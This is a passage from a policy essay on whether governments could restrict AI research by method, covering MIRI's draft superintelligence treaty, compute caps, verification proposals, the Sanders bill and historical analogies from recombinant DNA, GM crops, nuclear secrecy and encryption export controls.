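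The waiting period would not affect the Belgian algorithm, because it restricts only the use of a powerful new model. Engineers could still adopt a technique from a published paper on the day it appeared. The waiting period would matter more for methods that AI discovers. Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, a program that uses Gemini models to search for better algorithms, has already made training Gemini more efficient. If a new Gemini were much stronger than the last, the company would have to wait before using it this way. But a small program that searched only for better optimisers would not be a frontier model, so the company could use it immediately.

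Embedded evaluators might notice the algorithm much sooner, because someone with an employee's access could see the first experiments on small language models months before the large training run. But Amodei gives these evaluators the job of checking safety practices, and a faster way to train a model may not look like a safety matter until someone works out what it makes possible. If their instructions included watching for large gains in efficiency, they would probably give the earliest warning of any of these proposals. They would still be inside the big company, so they would not see the work at the university.

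### Would such rules favour large companies?

David Sacks, who co-chairs President Trump's council of science and technology advisers, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry shapes regulation to suit itself. His main argument, quoted by VandeHei and Allen, is that a large laboratory with one family of models can afford the fixed costs of audits and risk assessments, but the same rules would be unworkable for the many small custom models that businesses now use.

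Fixed costs take a larger share of a small company's revenue. If compliance cost $10 million a year (an invented figure), it would take 0.05% of revenue at a company that earned $20 billion and 20% at one that earned $50 million. Large companies could gain from this even if nobody planned it. Amodei's company, Anthropic, also has an obvious interest in the result. In September, Karpf (2026) noted in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Anthropic was winning the commercial race while asking everyone to slow down, and questioned whether the industry should police itself. Anthropic's interest is a reason to examine the details of any bill it drafts, but it doesn't show that outside testing is a bad idea.

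The strength of the objection depends on whom a law covers. Amodei's outline is about frontier models. A firm that fine-tunes a small model to sort its invoices is not training a frontier model, so the outline as written would not cover most of the custom models Sacks mentions. Sacks's objection was more persuasive in October, when he attacked a bill drafted by Anthropic that treated every model above 10²⁵ FLOP as frontier. According to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026), he accepted that some of the bill's ideas could be reasonable for true frontier companies but warned that the bill would eventually cover most of Silicon Valley. A fixed threshold does cover more companies as computing gets cheaper. A revenue or spending test would solve much of this problem.

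Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, reports that safety advocates attacked the bill from the other side, saying it would make a dangerous model harder to stop. Anthropic agreed to revise it.

Sacks would rather rely on product liability, under which companies pay for the harm their products cause, than on approvals. Strict European liability rules apply from 9 December 2026 (Constantin, 2026, *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*). Liability spares small companies the cost of audits, and it can cover narrow and general products alike. But it takes effect only after somebody has been hurt, later than any of the other approaches, and the injured person would normally sue the maker of the product rather than the inventor of an algorithm inside it. Amodei argues for keeping liability and adding regulation, in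 passages that Mowshowitz (2026) quotes with approval in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. He also wants federal rules to be a minimum that states can exceed.

Exempting small developers is the natural answer to Sacks, but the more carefully a law spares small teams, the longer a method discovered by one of them escapes regulators' notice. In the Belgian example, the law would not reach the algorithm until a large company adopted it. If a small company could build something dangerous with it first, a law limited to large developers would not cover that either.

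## Could a law restrict general AI research and leave narrow research free?

A law restricting research could cover a university team as easily as a large company, because it would depend on the work rather than who did it. The fullest proposal for such a law is a draft treaty by four researchers at MIRI, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). It would restrict research that makes general AI more powerful and leave people free to work on particular applications.

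The proposed treaty is meant to prevent superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than people at every mental task, until somebody knows how to build it safely. Its drafters think that could take decades. They accept that governments aren't ready to sign the treaty and suggest working up to it in stages. MIRI still promotes the plan, and its *Summary* (May 2026) covers the highlights of the treaty's fifteen articles.

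### What the treaty would restrict

The United States and China would run the treaty together. A technical body under them would set the detailed rules, and either country could veto its decisions. The rules on training would depend on compute.

| Compute for one training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² FLOP | No report or approval |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | Advance report, approval by inspectors, approved techniques only |
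| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Prohibited |

Before a monitored run, the technical body would receive the training code, access to the data and an estimate of the compute. American and Chinese inspectors at the site would both have to approve the run in writing. They would also check that the code used only techniques on an approved list.

The draft treaty is one of the few proposals to regulate AI methods directly. Unlike the EU's AI Act, it defines a method, and its definition includes architectures, optimisers, tokenisers, training algorithms and ways of preparing data. It leaves out techniques that don't change a model's parameters, such as better prompts.

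The upper limit is strict. DeepSeek-V3 took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, and by mid-2025 between 50 and 100 models had passed 10²⁴. People could keep using those models but could not train them much further, because the treaty limits further training to 10²³ FLOP.

Owners of groups of AI chips with more than the equivalent of 16 H100s, an Nvidia chip widely used for AI, would have to declare them and keep them in monitored facilities. Sixteen H100s can do 15,824 trillion floating-point operations (FLOP) a second and cost about $500,000 in 2025. At a realistic but optimistic speed, they would perform 10²² FLOP in about a week and 10²⁴ in two years. Someone with undeclared chips could therefore train small models easily, but a prohibited run would be impractical.

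These limits would weaken as methods improved. At the low end of the estimates in *The Closing Window*, the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold each year. A model that takes 10²⁴ FLOP today would take 10²² in about 4.2 years (ln 100 / ln 3), an amount that undeclared chips could supply in a week. At the high end, sixtyfold a year, the same drop would take a little over 13 months.

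Scher and colleagues also worry about sudden jumps, and their example is the transformer. They cite an estimate that it cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.2, or about two years of ordinary progress at once. (Gundlach and colleagues' later estimate, for training at large scale, is far higher.)

Article VIII therefore restricts research that would "materially advance toward ASI", short for artificial superintelligence, or make the treaty harder to verify. It lists four kinds:

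- better methods for training general-purpose systems, if they would significantly increase capabilities towards superintelligence or "dramatically reduce" the compute needed
- ways to train models on scattered machines outside monitored facilities, or to get around the compute limits
- advances in manufacturing AI chips
- faster or more efficient designs for AI chips.

Officials would class some of this research as controlled, which people could do under monitoring. They would prohibit the rest, and nobody could fund, teach or publish it. They could move the boundaries as the field changed. In an emergency, the head of the technical body could move them immediately, for up to 30 days.

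Under Scher and colleagues' proposal, application-specific research that "does not advance general cognitive capabilities" is "permitted and encouraged". Examples include medical diagnostics, drug discovery, climate modelling and robots for specific tasks. Article IX would have each country set up a secure way for people to report "inadvertent discoveries" that count as restricted research, and a way to contain them. Scher and colleagues evidently expected some permitted research to produce restricted results.

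### Would it have stopped the transformer?

Suppose the treaty had been in force in 2017. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* puts all the experiments in the transformer paper at about 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. (That is more than the figure for the final translator because it includes the test versions.) The team's eight GPUs could do about 85 TFLOP/s. The experiments were therefore far below both of the treaty's lines:

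monitoring line / compute used = 10²² / (4 × 10¹⁹) = 250

cluster line / hardware used = 15,824 / 85 ≈ 186

The actual gap in compute was even wider, because the treaty's threshold applies to each training run, while the estimate adds all the runs together. The training limits and chip rules would not have affected the discovery, and neither would the approved list, which applies only to monitored runs.

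The research restriction in Article VIII is hard to apply to this case. Work on a specific application, such as translation, is protected only if it doesn't advance general capabilities. The transformer clearly fails that condition in hindsight, but in June 2017 nobody could have shown that it would.

The wording of the restriction raises a similar problem. It covers improvements to methods for training general-purpose systems, and hardly any existed in 2017. Google's lawyers could have argued that a better translator was not a general-purpose system. An official could have replied that the design also worked for parsing, and that it beat earlier French translation systems with less than a quarter of the compute. But the draft doesn't say how large a saving must be to count as dramatic, and this saving was in translation.

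An official who took the promise of free narrow research seriously would probably have let the project go ahead. A more cautious official could have treated every new network architecture as controlled research, whatever its purpose. That rule would have covered the transformer, but it would also have required monitoring of many translation, speech and vision laboratories. Narrow researchers could then have applied existing methods freely, but would have needed supervision to invent new ones. The draft allows either approach, so the freedom it offers narrow research depends heavily on the officials who interpret it.

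The reporting channel might have helped if the team had recognised what it had found. The parsing result and the team's plans for other kinds of data were hints. But the draft only requires countries to set up the channel. It doesn't specify when a researcher must use it, and a report would have helped only before publication. Once the paper and code were public, officials could not realistically have contained a formula that fits on one line.

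The treaty would have been much better at stopping later models such as GPT-3. That model had 175 billion parameters and was trained on about 300 billion tokens, so by the usual rule of thumb its training took about 3 × 10²³ FLOP. OpenAI would have needed the inspectors' approval, and a list of techniques drawn up before June 2017 would not have included the transformer. The treaty would have banned any model trained with more than 10²⁴ FLOP, whatever its design.

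OpenAI's first two GPT models fell below the monitoring threshold, so the training rules would have missed them too. Article VIII fits that work much better, because both teams wrote that they wanted general systems. A research ban worded this way is easier to apply to researchers who state a general aim than to translation researchers who don't have one.

The approved list avoids this difficulty because it doesn't require anyone to predict which paper will matter. Inspectors only have to notice that a large training run uses something new. They can then decide whether to approve it, with several years of published experiments as evidence.

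### Large narrow models

The freedom in Article VIII covers research but not training a large model for a narrow purpose. Training Evo 2, the DNA model, took roughly 2.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, more than twice the treaty's upper limit. The EU, by contrast, doesn't limit the compute of models that count as narrow.

The technical body could make exceptions for self-driving cars, medical technology and other work that its head considered safe. An exception could allow a supervised run above 10²⁴ FLOP or create a presumption of approval for a run below it. A narrow purpose could therefore still help a project qualify for an exception, but an official would have to agree. This works better for biological models than relying on the provider's own description, because an official could refuse an exception for a model that designs viruses and grant one for a model that reads mammograms, although both are narrow.

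### Could compute limits do the job alone?

If inventing new methods took a lot of compute, governments could limit compute without having to judge the research. Barnett's catalogue of 36 innovations lets us test whether it does. For each paper that gave enough information, he estimated the compute and hardware used in the experiments. Six of his examples show how much both vary.

| Method | Compute (FLOP) | Hardware (TFLOP/s) |
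|---|---|---|
| Byte-pair encoding | 9.0 × 10¹⁸ | 23 |
| AdamW | 1.8 × 10¹⁹ | No estimate |
| Transformer | 4.0 × 10¹⁹ | 85 |
| RMSNorm | 1.4 × 10²⁰ | 149 |
| FlashAttention | 6.2 × 10²⁰ | 2,540 |
| ZeRO | Negligible | 50,000 |

FlashAttention is a faster way to compute attention on a GPU. In this small group of methods, only ZeRO, which came from work on large language models, needed more hardware than the treaty would let people keep undeclared. The treaty's cluster threshold would therefore apply to research on a method built for general AI, but not to research on the methods that came from translation.

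Barnett considered two kinds of cap, one on the operations a researcher can use in a given period (for instance, 10²¹ FLOP a month) and one on the hardware a researcher can own (for instance, about five H100s). He then counted how many of the innovations each kind of cap would have allowed at different sizes. A cap at the compute used to train GPT-2 would have allowed about half of them, and so would a cap of eight H100s. The treaty is looser on both counts, since it leaves 16 H100s undeclared and runs of up to 10²² FLOP unmonitored.

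One reason is that a quarter of the innovations needed almost no compute. They speed up a calculation without changing its result, so researchers could test them without training a whole model, though some of the tests needed a lot of hardware.

Some of Barnett's caveats suggest that caps would do even less than this. Researchers under a cap would waste less compute, run their machines for longer and stop unpromising experiments sooner. They might also turn to methods that need little compute, which a government relying on compute limits should fear most.

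Other caveats suggest that caps would have a larger effect than Barnett's figures imply. The figures leave out failed attempts, companies' secret methods, and most of the tests that later confirmed each method on larger models.

Among innovations that used a significant amount of compute, the total compute used rose about 2.5-fold a year, much faster than chips became cheaper. If that growth continued until 2028, the median innovation would use 10²⁴ FLOP, and a cap at that level might slow progress. But researchers may have used more compute partly because they had more of it, so the trend doesn't show that they needed it.

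The best reply to Barnett's result is that inventing a method is only part of the work. Scher (2026) points out in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* that practitioners report many ideas that do well in small experiments and then fail in large models. Gundlach and colleagues also found that some of the most important gains depend on scale. Anyone secretly trying to build more powerful AI would therefore need large experiments to find out which ideas were worth pursuing, and inspectors would be more likely to notice those experiments.

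This reply is strong for secret projects but weaker for open research on narrow tasks. Vaswani and colleagues had reason enough to publish their design because it was already the best translator they could build. They didn't need to know what it would do in a model thousands of times larger, and other people could run those experiments later.

### How inspectors could check

Scher lists 28 ways to check whether people are obeying a ban on research. He considers three kinds of offender: secret government projects, established AI companies, and academics or others with few resources who continue the banned research.

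Eight of the measures aim to find secret projects. They include rewards and asylum for whistleblowers, spying, interviews with researchers, international search warrants and sting operations. Scher also includes polygraphs, although scientists have not established that they work as screening tools. He thinks whistleblowers and intelligence agencies would probably find the most projects.

Twelve of the measures are for organisations that have declared themselves high-risk, such as today's leading AI companies. AI programs could read all of these organisations' code and flag anything that looked like a new training method, and auditors could work on site full-time. Researchers might have to register their plans, submit papers for review before publication, and use computers that record what they do.

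Five more measures apply to declared chips. Inspectors could review large training runs for unfamiliar methods, or scan what people ask AI models to do. The last three are meant to stop anyone from building an AI that can do AI research, and to keep such systems and companies' existing secrets from spreading.

The main weakness is in tracking chips. About half of Barnett's innovations needed less computing power than eight H100s, and Scher calls a cluster of that size "effectively undetectable". People are easier to track if, as Scher thinks, only thousands or tens of thousands have the skills to advance the most capable AI. He guesses that criminalizing the research would cut total effort to 1–10% of its earlier level, but calls this figure speculative.

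Most of these measures are designed to catch people who know they are breaking the rules, and the three Belgian speech researchers would not know. They would have no secret for a whistleblower to reveal, and their laboratory would probably not be on the high-risk list. Registering their plans would not help much, since Scher himself notes that it is hard to predict where research will lead. A reviewer might notice a fourfold saving in compute before publication, but only if speech laboratories had to submit their papers. Reviewing large training runs would work better, because an inspector could spot the algorithm when a company tried to use it, wherever it came from.

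Narrow researchers could still face a good deal of monitoring. Under Article IX, each country would keep in touch with people working in "areas adjacent to restricted research", and inspectors could interview them and track their job changes. Designing networks for speech or translation is one such area. Scher warns that governments could misuse some of these powers for political repression or to suppress legitimate research.

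Scher and colleagues reply that superintelligence would be a greater threat to freedom, because between one and ten people might control it. This is a serious answer for anyone who expects superintelligence soon, but others would have to accept the definite drawbacks of monitoring to guard against a danger they doubt.

### When AI does the research

*The Closing Window*, also by Barnett, describes fifteen ways governments could lose the ability to restrain AI and rates how easily they could recover from each. A country that refuses inspections can agree to them later, but a failed research ban would be difficult to repair. The progress that followed would be almost impossible to reverse, because people would still know the methods.

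A ban could fail if researchers moved to countries that didn't cooperate, or if governments hid research in classified programmes closed to foreign inspectors. It could also fail if AI took over the research, because the treaty's checks on people depend on there being few experts to watch. Once AI can do the work, as Scher points out, a secret project no longer needs experts, only chips.

A developer might use 10,000 to 100,000 GPUs to train a leading model, but can run a copy on a few. The largest open models take up about a terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. Nobody has found a way to prove that every copy of a model has been deleted. Scher sees one advantage in that inspectors could monitor AI systems closely without the legal and moral objections that monitoring people would raise.

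This part of the draft is already out of date. It would let people keep running existing models without checks on what they used them for, because in August 2025 the models didn't seem able to speed up AI research much. In November 2026 METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI, estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. It attributed most of the acceleration to the use of AI in research, according to Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026). A treaty signed now would probably have to require monitoring of how people use existing models, which Scher and colleagues had hoped to avoid because it is more intrusive.

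Automated research also changes which narrow systems look harmless. Scher suggests that a treaty might prevent AI that can do AI research by limiting code to 5% of a model's training data and capping scores on tests of research ability. A model built only to write programs would break the first rule, while a general chatbot that was poor at programming could satisfy both. If the main worry is that AI will improve itself, programming is among the narrow tasks a government has least reason to exempt.

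### Where the boundary would fall in practice

Lawmakers are already trying to write such boundaries. In early September, Perrigo (2026) reported in *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* on bills in the United States and Britain that would ban superintelligent AI. Later that month, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill that would ban superintelligence and pause advanced AI development until a new federal department had set rules. Cappelletti (2026) reports in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* that penalties could reach 20 years in prison and that the bill has little chance in the Republican-controlled Congress.

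*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar's summary of their bill, defines superintelligence partly by breadth. The term covers any AI that matches or exceeds people "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or that could easily be changed to do so. It also covers AI able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity.

The bill also bans systems outside that definition if they have a "precursor" trait, meaning one that "could lead to" superintelligence. One such trait is the ability to automate or greatly accelerate AI research. Reason objects that this would outlaw systems already in use, since the bill's sponsors have said that today's models can automate research. It also objects that people could face criminal penalties for reckless as well as deliberate violations.

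The objection about existing systems seems right, though some supporters of the bill may see that effect as its purpose. The wording also has odd results for narrow AI. A program that only searched for better optimisers could be illegal if it sped up research enough. The 2017 translator could not do AI research, so it would not have had this trait, even though its architecture did more for general AI than most programs ever will. The bill classifies systems by their abilities, and the translator's abilities did not show what people would do with its architecture.

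Scher and colleagues' draft does cover methods, but its boundary is no clearer. They admit that their definition of AI may be too broad and shouldn't apply to spellcheckers or image recognition. In *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, a talk summarised on the website of the research group FAR.AI, Scher (2025) acknowledged that inspectors would find it hard to tell benign AI work from dangerous work. Under the draft treaty, researchers could ask an office for a ruling, but that would help a large company with lawyers more than a doctoral student with an idea about speech. If a mistake could lead to prison, many careful people would drop some permitted research along with the prohibited kind.

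### Lost benefits and countries that don't join

Restricting general methods would also hold back narrow products, which use the same methods. A better optimiser can train a more accurate mammogram reader as well as a more capable chatbot. The treaty restricts research on more efficient chips, which would make both cheaper to run. Scher and colleagues hope that the damage outside AI would be negligible, but accept that restrictions within AI might have to be fairly broad. Barnett accepts that limits would delay benefits as well as risks, and thinks it is probably worth giving up some speed for safety.

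Nobody has measured how much narrow AI could still improve with existing methods. If hospitals have barely begun to use them, a freeze might do patients little harm for some years. The harm would grow the longer the freeze lasted, and *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) says it is still unclear under what conditions countries should relax such limits. Scher and colleagues suggest waiting until researchers have spent years successfully solving problems of AI control, so a speech laboratory could not plan around a known end date.

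They argue that we should accept this loss because even a 10% chance of human extinction would be intolerable. A reader who accepts that figure and believes the treaty would greatly reduce it can easily justify giving up some better diagnostic tools, but one who thinks the risk is thousands of times smaller has much less reason to do so.

The treaty would also need almost every country to take part. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If the two countries stopped together but didn't enforce the limits elsewhere, somebody else would probably catch up within a couple of years. Scher and colleagues therefore propose denying AI chips to countries outside the treaty, imposing sanctions if necessary, and, as a last resort, disrupting any project that came close to superintelligence.

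Denying chips is the most practical of these measures, because only a few companies can make the most advanced ones. It would do little to prevent another discovery like the transformer, which took eight GPUs that are now a decade old. A laboratory outside the treaty could make such a discovery while working on translation and publish it. The chip controls would matter afterwards, when somebody tried to use the discovery to train a large model.

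## What happened when other technologies were regulated by method?

Writers on AI policy often draw on earlier cases in which governments restricted scientific methods. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) reviews 43 works that take lessons from nuclear technology, and MIRI's draft treaty cites both nuclear secrecy and the early limits on genetic engineering. Rules on how scientists carried out risky experiments worked fairly well. Attempts to stop a method from spreading did worse, except where using the method also required something scarce, such as plutonium.

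### Recombinant DNA

In the early 1970s biologists learned to take a gene from one species and insert it into another, usually a bacterium. Some worried that an altered bacterium might escape and cause disease. In July 1974 a committee chaired by Paul Berg of Stanford asked scientists everywhere to put off certain experiments. In February 1975 about 150 people from 15 countries met at Asilomar, in California, to decide how the work could resume.

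The participants at the Asilomar conference allowed most recombinant DNA research, with precautions that depended on the experiment. The *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* sets out four grades of risk, with precautions ranging from wearing laboratory coats and not eating at the bench to air locks, showers and filtered exhaust air. Experiments with random pieces of primate DNA, which might contain hidden viruses, required a moderate-risk laboratory and a weakened host. Researchers could use the same technique in a low-risk laboratory if the DNA was purified and had a known, harmless function. The participants put off a few experiments, such as cloning toxin genes.

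The National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds much American medical research, turned these ideas into detailed guidelines in 1976. The Asilomar participants had wanted protection to be strictest at the start and to change with the evidence. In 1977, experts at a workshop concluded that K-12, the usual laboratory strain of the bacterium *E. coli*, was harmless and that inserting DNA could not turn it into a pathogen. NIH lowered its requirements in 1978 and 1980, and in July 1981 it exempted K-12 research from the guidelines. About 80% of all studies used that strain, according to *The NIH Recombinant DNA Guidelines* (Johnson, 1982). The exemption was based on evidence about the organism, not on the purpose of the research.

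In 1983, the NIH official Talbot reported in *Development of the National Institutes of Health Guidelines for Recombinant DNA Research* that thousands of laboratories had made millions of recombinant clones without any demonstrated hazard. It seems more likely that the danger was small to begin with than that the precautions worked, since no hazard appeared after NIH relaxed the rules.

The NIH guidelines on recombinant DNA bound only researchers with federal money. Members of Congress introduced 16 bills on recombinant DNA in 1977, several of which would have covered private industry, but none reached the floor of either chamber. Most companies complied voluntarily, and a few towns and states made the guidelines compulsory. Cambridge, Massachusetts, halted the riskier experiments at Harvard and MIT for six months while a board of residents, including a nurse and the owner of a heating-oil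 business, heard more than 75 hours of testimony. The board then recommended letting the work go ahead with a few extra restrictions. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* notes that the guidelines still apply only to institutions that accept NIH grants.

The other gap was weapons. In June 1982 the NIH's advisory committee decided not to add a ban on using recombinant DNA for biological warfare, because a 1972 international convention already prohibited such weapons. The Soviet Union had joined that convention but was secretly running an enormous weapons programme that used genetic engineering. The NIH's rules, written for cooperative scientists, could not stop it.

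American policy still treats biological research according to how hazardous it is. Chan and colleagues report that in July 2026 the government barred federal support for defined kinds of dangerous gain-of-function research, which can make a pathogen more harmful or easier to spread, and set up risk-based oversight for other life sciences research.

The Asilomar rules were meant to keep organisms inside the laboratory, and biologists remained free to publish and teach recombinant DNA techniques. *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) cites Asilomar as evidence that scientists may restrict the dissemination of dangerous research, but it is better evidence that they may restrict experiments.

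### Genetically modified crops

The European Union has defined genetically modified organisms by technique since 1990. If a developer altered a plant's genes in a way that doesn't happen through mating or natural recombination, the plant generally needed a risk assessment and an authorisation before anyone could sell it. The United States decided in 1986 to rely on its existing laws on food, pesticides and plant pests, and to look mainly at the finished product.

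Oddly, the European approach could treat two plants with the same mutation differently. For decades, breeders had exposed seeds to radiation or chemicals to cause random mutations, and the EU exempted the resulting plants because the technique had a long safety record. Gene-editing tools such as CRISPR can make a chosen change at a chosen place, but in 2018 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that the exemption didn't cover plants made with them. If two breeders produced the same mutation, only the one who had used the more precise tool would need an authorisation. An inspector might not be able to tell the two plants apart, because their DNA could be identical at that spot.

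The American system also depended on technique more than its reputation suggests. The Department of Agriculture could regulate plants made with genetic material from plant pests, and developers often used a plant-infecting bacterium to carry new genes into a crop. In 2011 the department decided it could not regulate a weedkiller-resistant lawn grass from the company Scotts, because Scotts had inserted the genes with a "gene gun" and used no material from plant pests. Critics worried about the grass's resistance to weedkiller, which would have been the same with either method.

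The EU has partly changed its approach. *Update on Gene Editing in Agriculture in the EU* (Regnault-Roger, Thibier and Pezzotti, 2026) describes Regulation 2026/1388, adopted on 17 June 2026, which divides plants made with new genomic techniques (NGTs) into two categories. NGT-1 plants have a limited number of changes, of kinds that conventional breeding could also have produced. Once officials have verified this, the law treats them like conventional plants. Plants with more extensive changes are NGT-2 and stay under the rules for genetically modified organisms (European Parliament, *New genomic techniques for plants to boost innovation in sustainable agriculture*, 2026).

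Europe Sun's *EP adopts new genomic techniques for plants to boost innovation* describes the reform as a shift towards regulating plants by their final genetic makeup instead of how they were made. Lawmakers also excluded plants engineered to tolerate herbicides or produce insecticide from the NGT-1 category, however small the genetic change. EUbusiness' *New GMOs* (2026) carried the objection that Parliament's vote failed to protect farmers, consumers and breeders.

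The new rules apply two years after the regulation enters into force, so breeders must follow the old technique-based rules until at least the summer of 2028, a decade after the court's ruling. Gene-edited farm animals and microorganisms get no simplified route.

### Nuclear secrets

Physicists began keeping nuclear secrets before any government required it. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) describes how Leo Szilard persuaded colleagues to withhold results that might help Germany build a bomb. One unpublished paper showed that graphite would work well in a reactor. German scientists measured graphite themselves, got the wrong result and turned to heavy water, but never got enough of it.

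The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 required secrecy for all data on making or using atomic weapons, producing fissionable material, and using that material for power, unless officials decided that publication was safe. The requirement applied from the moment the information existed, even if a private citizen had worked it out without seeing a government document. Lawyers call such information "born secret". In 1954 Congress loosened the rule so that companies could build nuclear power stations.

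The born-secret rule has had one real test in court, in 1979. *The Progressive*, a Wisconsin magazine, planned to print an article by Howard Morland explaining how a hydrogen bomb works, which he had pieced together from public sources and interviews. A federal judge blocked it. About six months later a local newspaper, the *Press Connection*, printed a letter containing much the same information. The government dropped the case, and the magazine published its article. No higher court ruled on whether the rule is constitutional, and it is still in force.

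The rule delayed one magazine until a letter to a newspaper made it ineffective. Yet only nine countries have nuclear weapons, and Mark and Scher point out that there are no widely reported cases of a non-state group obtaining one. Secrecy may have helped, but it is hard to say how much. A terrorist group with a perfect design would still need plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very difficult to make and fairly easy to guard.

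### Encryption

For most of the 1990s, American law treated strong encryption software as a weapon, and anyone who wanted to export it needed a licence. Companies generally got permission only for weak versions. Netscape, for instance, offered its web browser with 128-bit keys at home and 40-bit keys abroad. Each extra bit doubles the number of keys that an attacker may have to try:

2⁴⁰ ≈ 1.1 × 10¹²

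2¹²⁸ ≈ 3.4 × 10³⁸

In 1995 Damien Doligez, a researcher in France, broke one of Netscape's 40-bit keys in eight days, mostly on idle computers.

The controls worked on companies that sold boxed software, but they couldn't stop the method from spreading. The American programmer Phil Zimmermann released the encryption program PGP for free in 1991, and copies soon appeared overseas. The controls didn't cover printed books, so PGP's supporters published its code as a book, and volunteers in Europe scanned the pages and rebuilt the program.

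Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student at Berkeley, devised an encryption method called Snuffle and wanted to publish a paper about it along with the source code, the version of a program that people write and read. Officials told him he needed a licence. He sued, arguing that he couldn't freely teach his own algorithm or discuss it at conferences. A district court ruled in 1996 that the code was speech. A panel of appeal judges also ruled for him in 1999, but their decision didn't cover object code, the version that only a machine reads. The appeal court then withdrew the panel's ruling so that a larger group of judges could rehear the case, but the government changed its rules first. Because the ruling was withdrawn, it doesn't bind other courts.

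The government relaxed its controls partly because of the lawsuit, but also because foreign companies were selling strong encryption and online shops needed it. In 1996 President Clinton moved commercial encryption off the weapons list and put it under ordinary export controls. From January 2000, companies could export most retail encryption products, whatever the key length, after a single review, and programmers could post open-source encryption code online if they notified the government.

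The controls were meant to help American intelligence agencies read foreign messages, but some of the damage outlasted the policy. Fifteen years later, in 2015, researchers found that many websites still accepted the old export-grade keys and that an attacker could trick a modern browser into using one, which exposed ordinary Americans to hackers.

### What the US Constitution would allow

Mark and Scher ask which restrictions on AI American courts would uphold. (Aaron Scher also helped draft the treaty.) Because the First Amendment protects freedom of speech, the answer depends largely on whether a rule stops somebody from publishing an idea or from building or releasing a working system.

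If Congress let officials classify AI research, as the Atomic Energy Act does for nuclear research, an order forbidding a scientist to publish a classified training method would be a prior restraint. Courts presume that such orders are unconstitutional. Since the Pentagon Papers case of 1971, when the government failed to stop newspapers from printing a secret history of the Vietnam War, it has had to show that publication would surely cause "direct, immediate, and irreparable" damage. The judge in the *Progressive* case accepted that argument for an article about the hydrogen bomb. "Attention Is All You Need" reported better machine translation from English into German in June 2017, and the government would have had to make the same argument to block it.

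A licence to release a model is easier to defend. Mark and Scher think courts would probably treat it as an administrative prior restraint, like a permit for a march. The government may require such a permit if it sets clear standards, decides promptly, lets applicants appeal to a judge and accepts the burden of justifying a refusal.

How strictly courts review a licensing rule would depend on what its tests examine. If the rule doesn't single out particular ideas or topics, the government needs to show only that the rule is substantially related to an important interest. A test of whether a model explains how to make a biological weapon might count as a rule about content. The government would then have to meet a much higher standard, with a compelling interest and a narrowly drawn rule. But in 2010 the Supreme Court let the government forbid a charity from teaching peaceful conflict resolution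 to designated terrorist groups, without proof that the groups were about to attack the United States. Mark and Scher expect judges to find an argument about biological weapons more convincing than one about humans losing control of AI, which may seem too abstract.

They also think the Constitution protects some parts of an AI system more than others. People write, read and discuss training algorithms, so those are probably protected speech, especially in universities. A model's weights instruct a machine and nobody reads them as an argument, so they probably aren't protected. The First Amendment doesn't cover computer hardware. A cap on the chips used to train a model is therefore much easier to defend in court than a ban on explaining how to train it more efficiently. The treaty's ban on publishing and teaching prohibited research would face the hardest constitutional test.

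This is a prediction about unsettled law. The Supreme Court has never decided whether software is speech, and judges have often upheld limits on what code does, including limits on exports of nuclear reactor software and files for making untraceable guns. Still, the authors are sympathetic to restricting research, which makes their doubts about classification more persuasive.

Even a constitutional rule would need a new law behind it. No federal agency now has the power to license AI models in general or to classify AI research. Since 2022 the Supreme Court has been strict about requiring clear authority from Congress for rules of great economic or political importance. An agency with that authority would then have to go through a White House review of up to 90 days, typically 30 to 60 days of public comment, and a second review of up to 90:

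90 + 60 + 90 = 240 days

That excludes the time to draft the rule and answer the comments. Mark and Scher want Congress to waive some of these steps for AI. Without a waiver, officials who noticed a worrying method in a paper would need most of a year to add it to a list, and by then anyone interested would have the paper.

### How closely AI resembles these cases

Controls on a method are more likely to work if its users need something scarce, few people can practise it, and officials can tell harmful uses from harmless ones. How well AI meets these conditions depends on whether the rule targets a new method or the very large models that companies build with it.

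| What the rule controls | Physical bottleneck | Few people able to do it | Harmful uses distinguishable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA | Weak | Only at first | Often, by the gene and the host |
| Modified crops | Weak | No | By trait, rarely by technique |
| Nuclear weapons | Strong | Only at first | Partly, since power stations share the physics |
| Encryption | None | No | No |
| A new AI method | Weak | Few invent, many can copy | Rarely |
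| A very large AI model | Strong for now | Yes, for now | Partly, by testing |

Computer chips are the obvious physical bottleneck for AI. Scher and colleagues note that the Taiwanese company TSMC makes about 90% of the most advanced logic chips, and that only the Dutch company ASML makes the extreme-ultraviolet machines needed to produce them. *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* calls computing power the most robust point of control, because people can easily copy algorithms and data.

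But a method can be invented with very little compute, as the transformer was on eight GPUs. Compute may not remain a bottleneck for large models either. Bomb-makers can't keep cutting the plutonium in a bomb by a large factor every year, as AI developers have more or less done with the compute needed for a given level of performance. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) cites an estimate that the cost of training a model as good as GPT-3 fell from $4.6 million in 2020 to $450,000 in 2022. Chips also have far more legitimate buyers than plutonium does, so inspectors would have much more to check.

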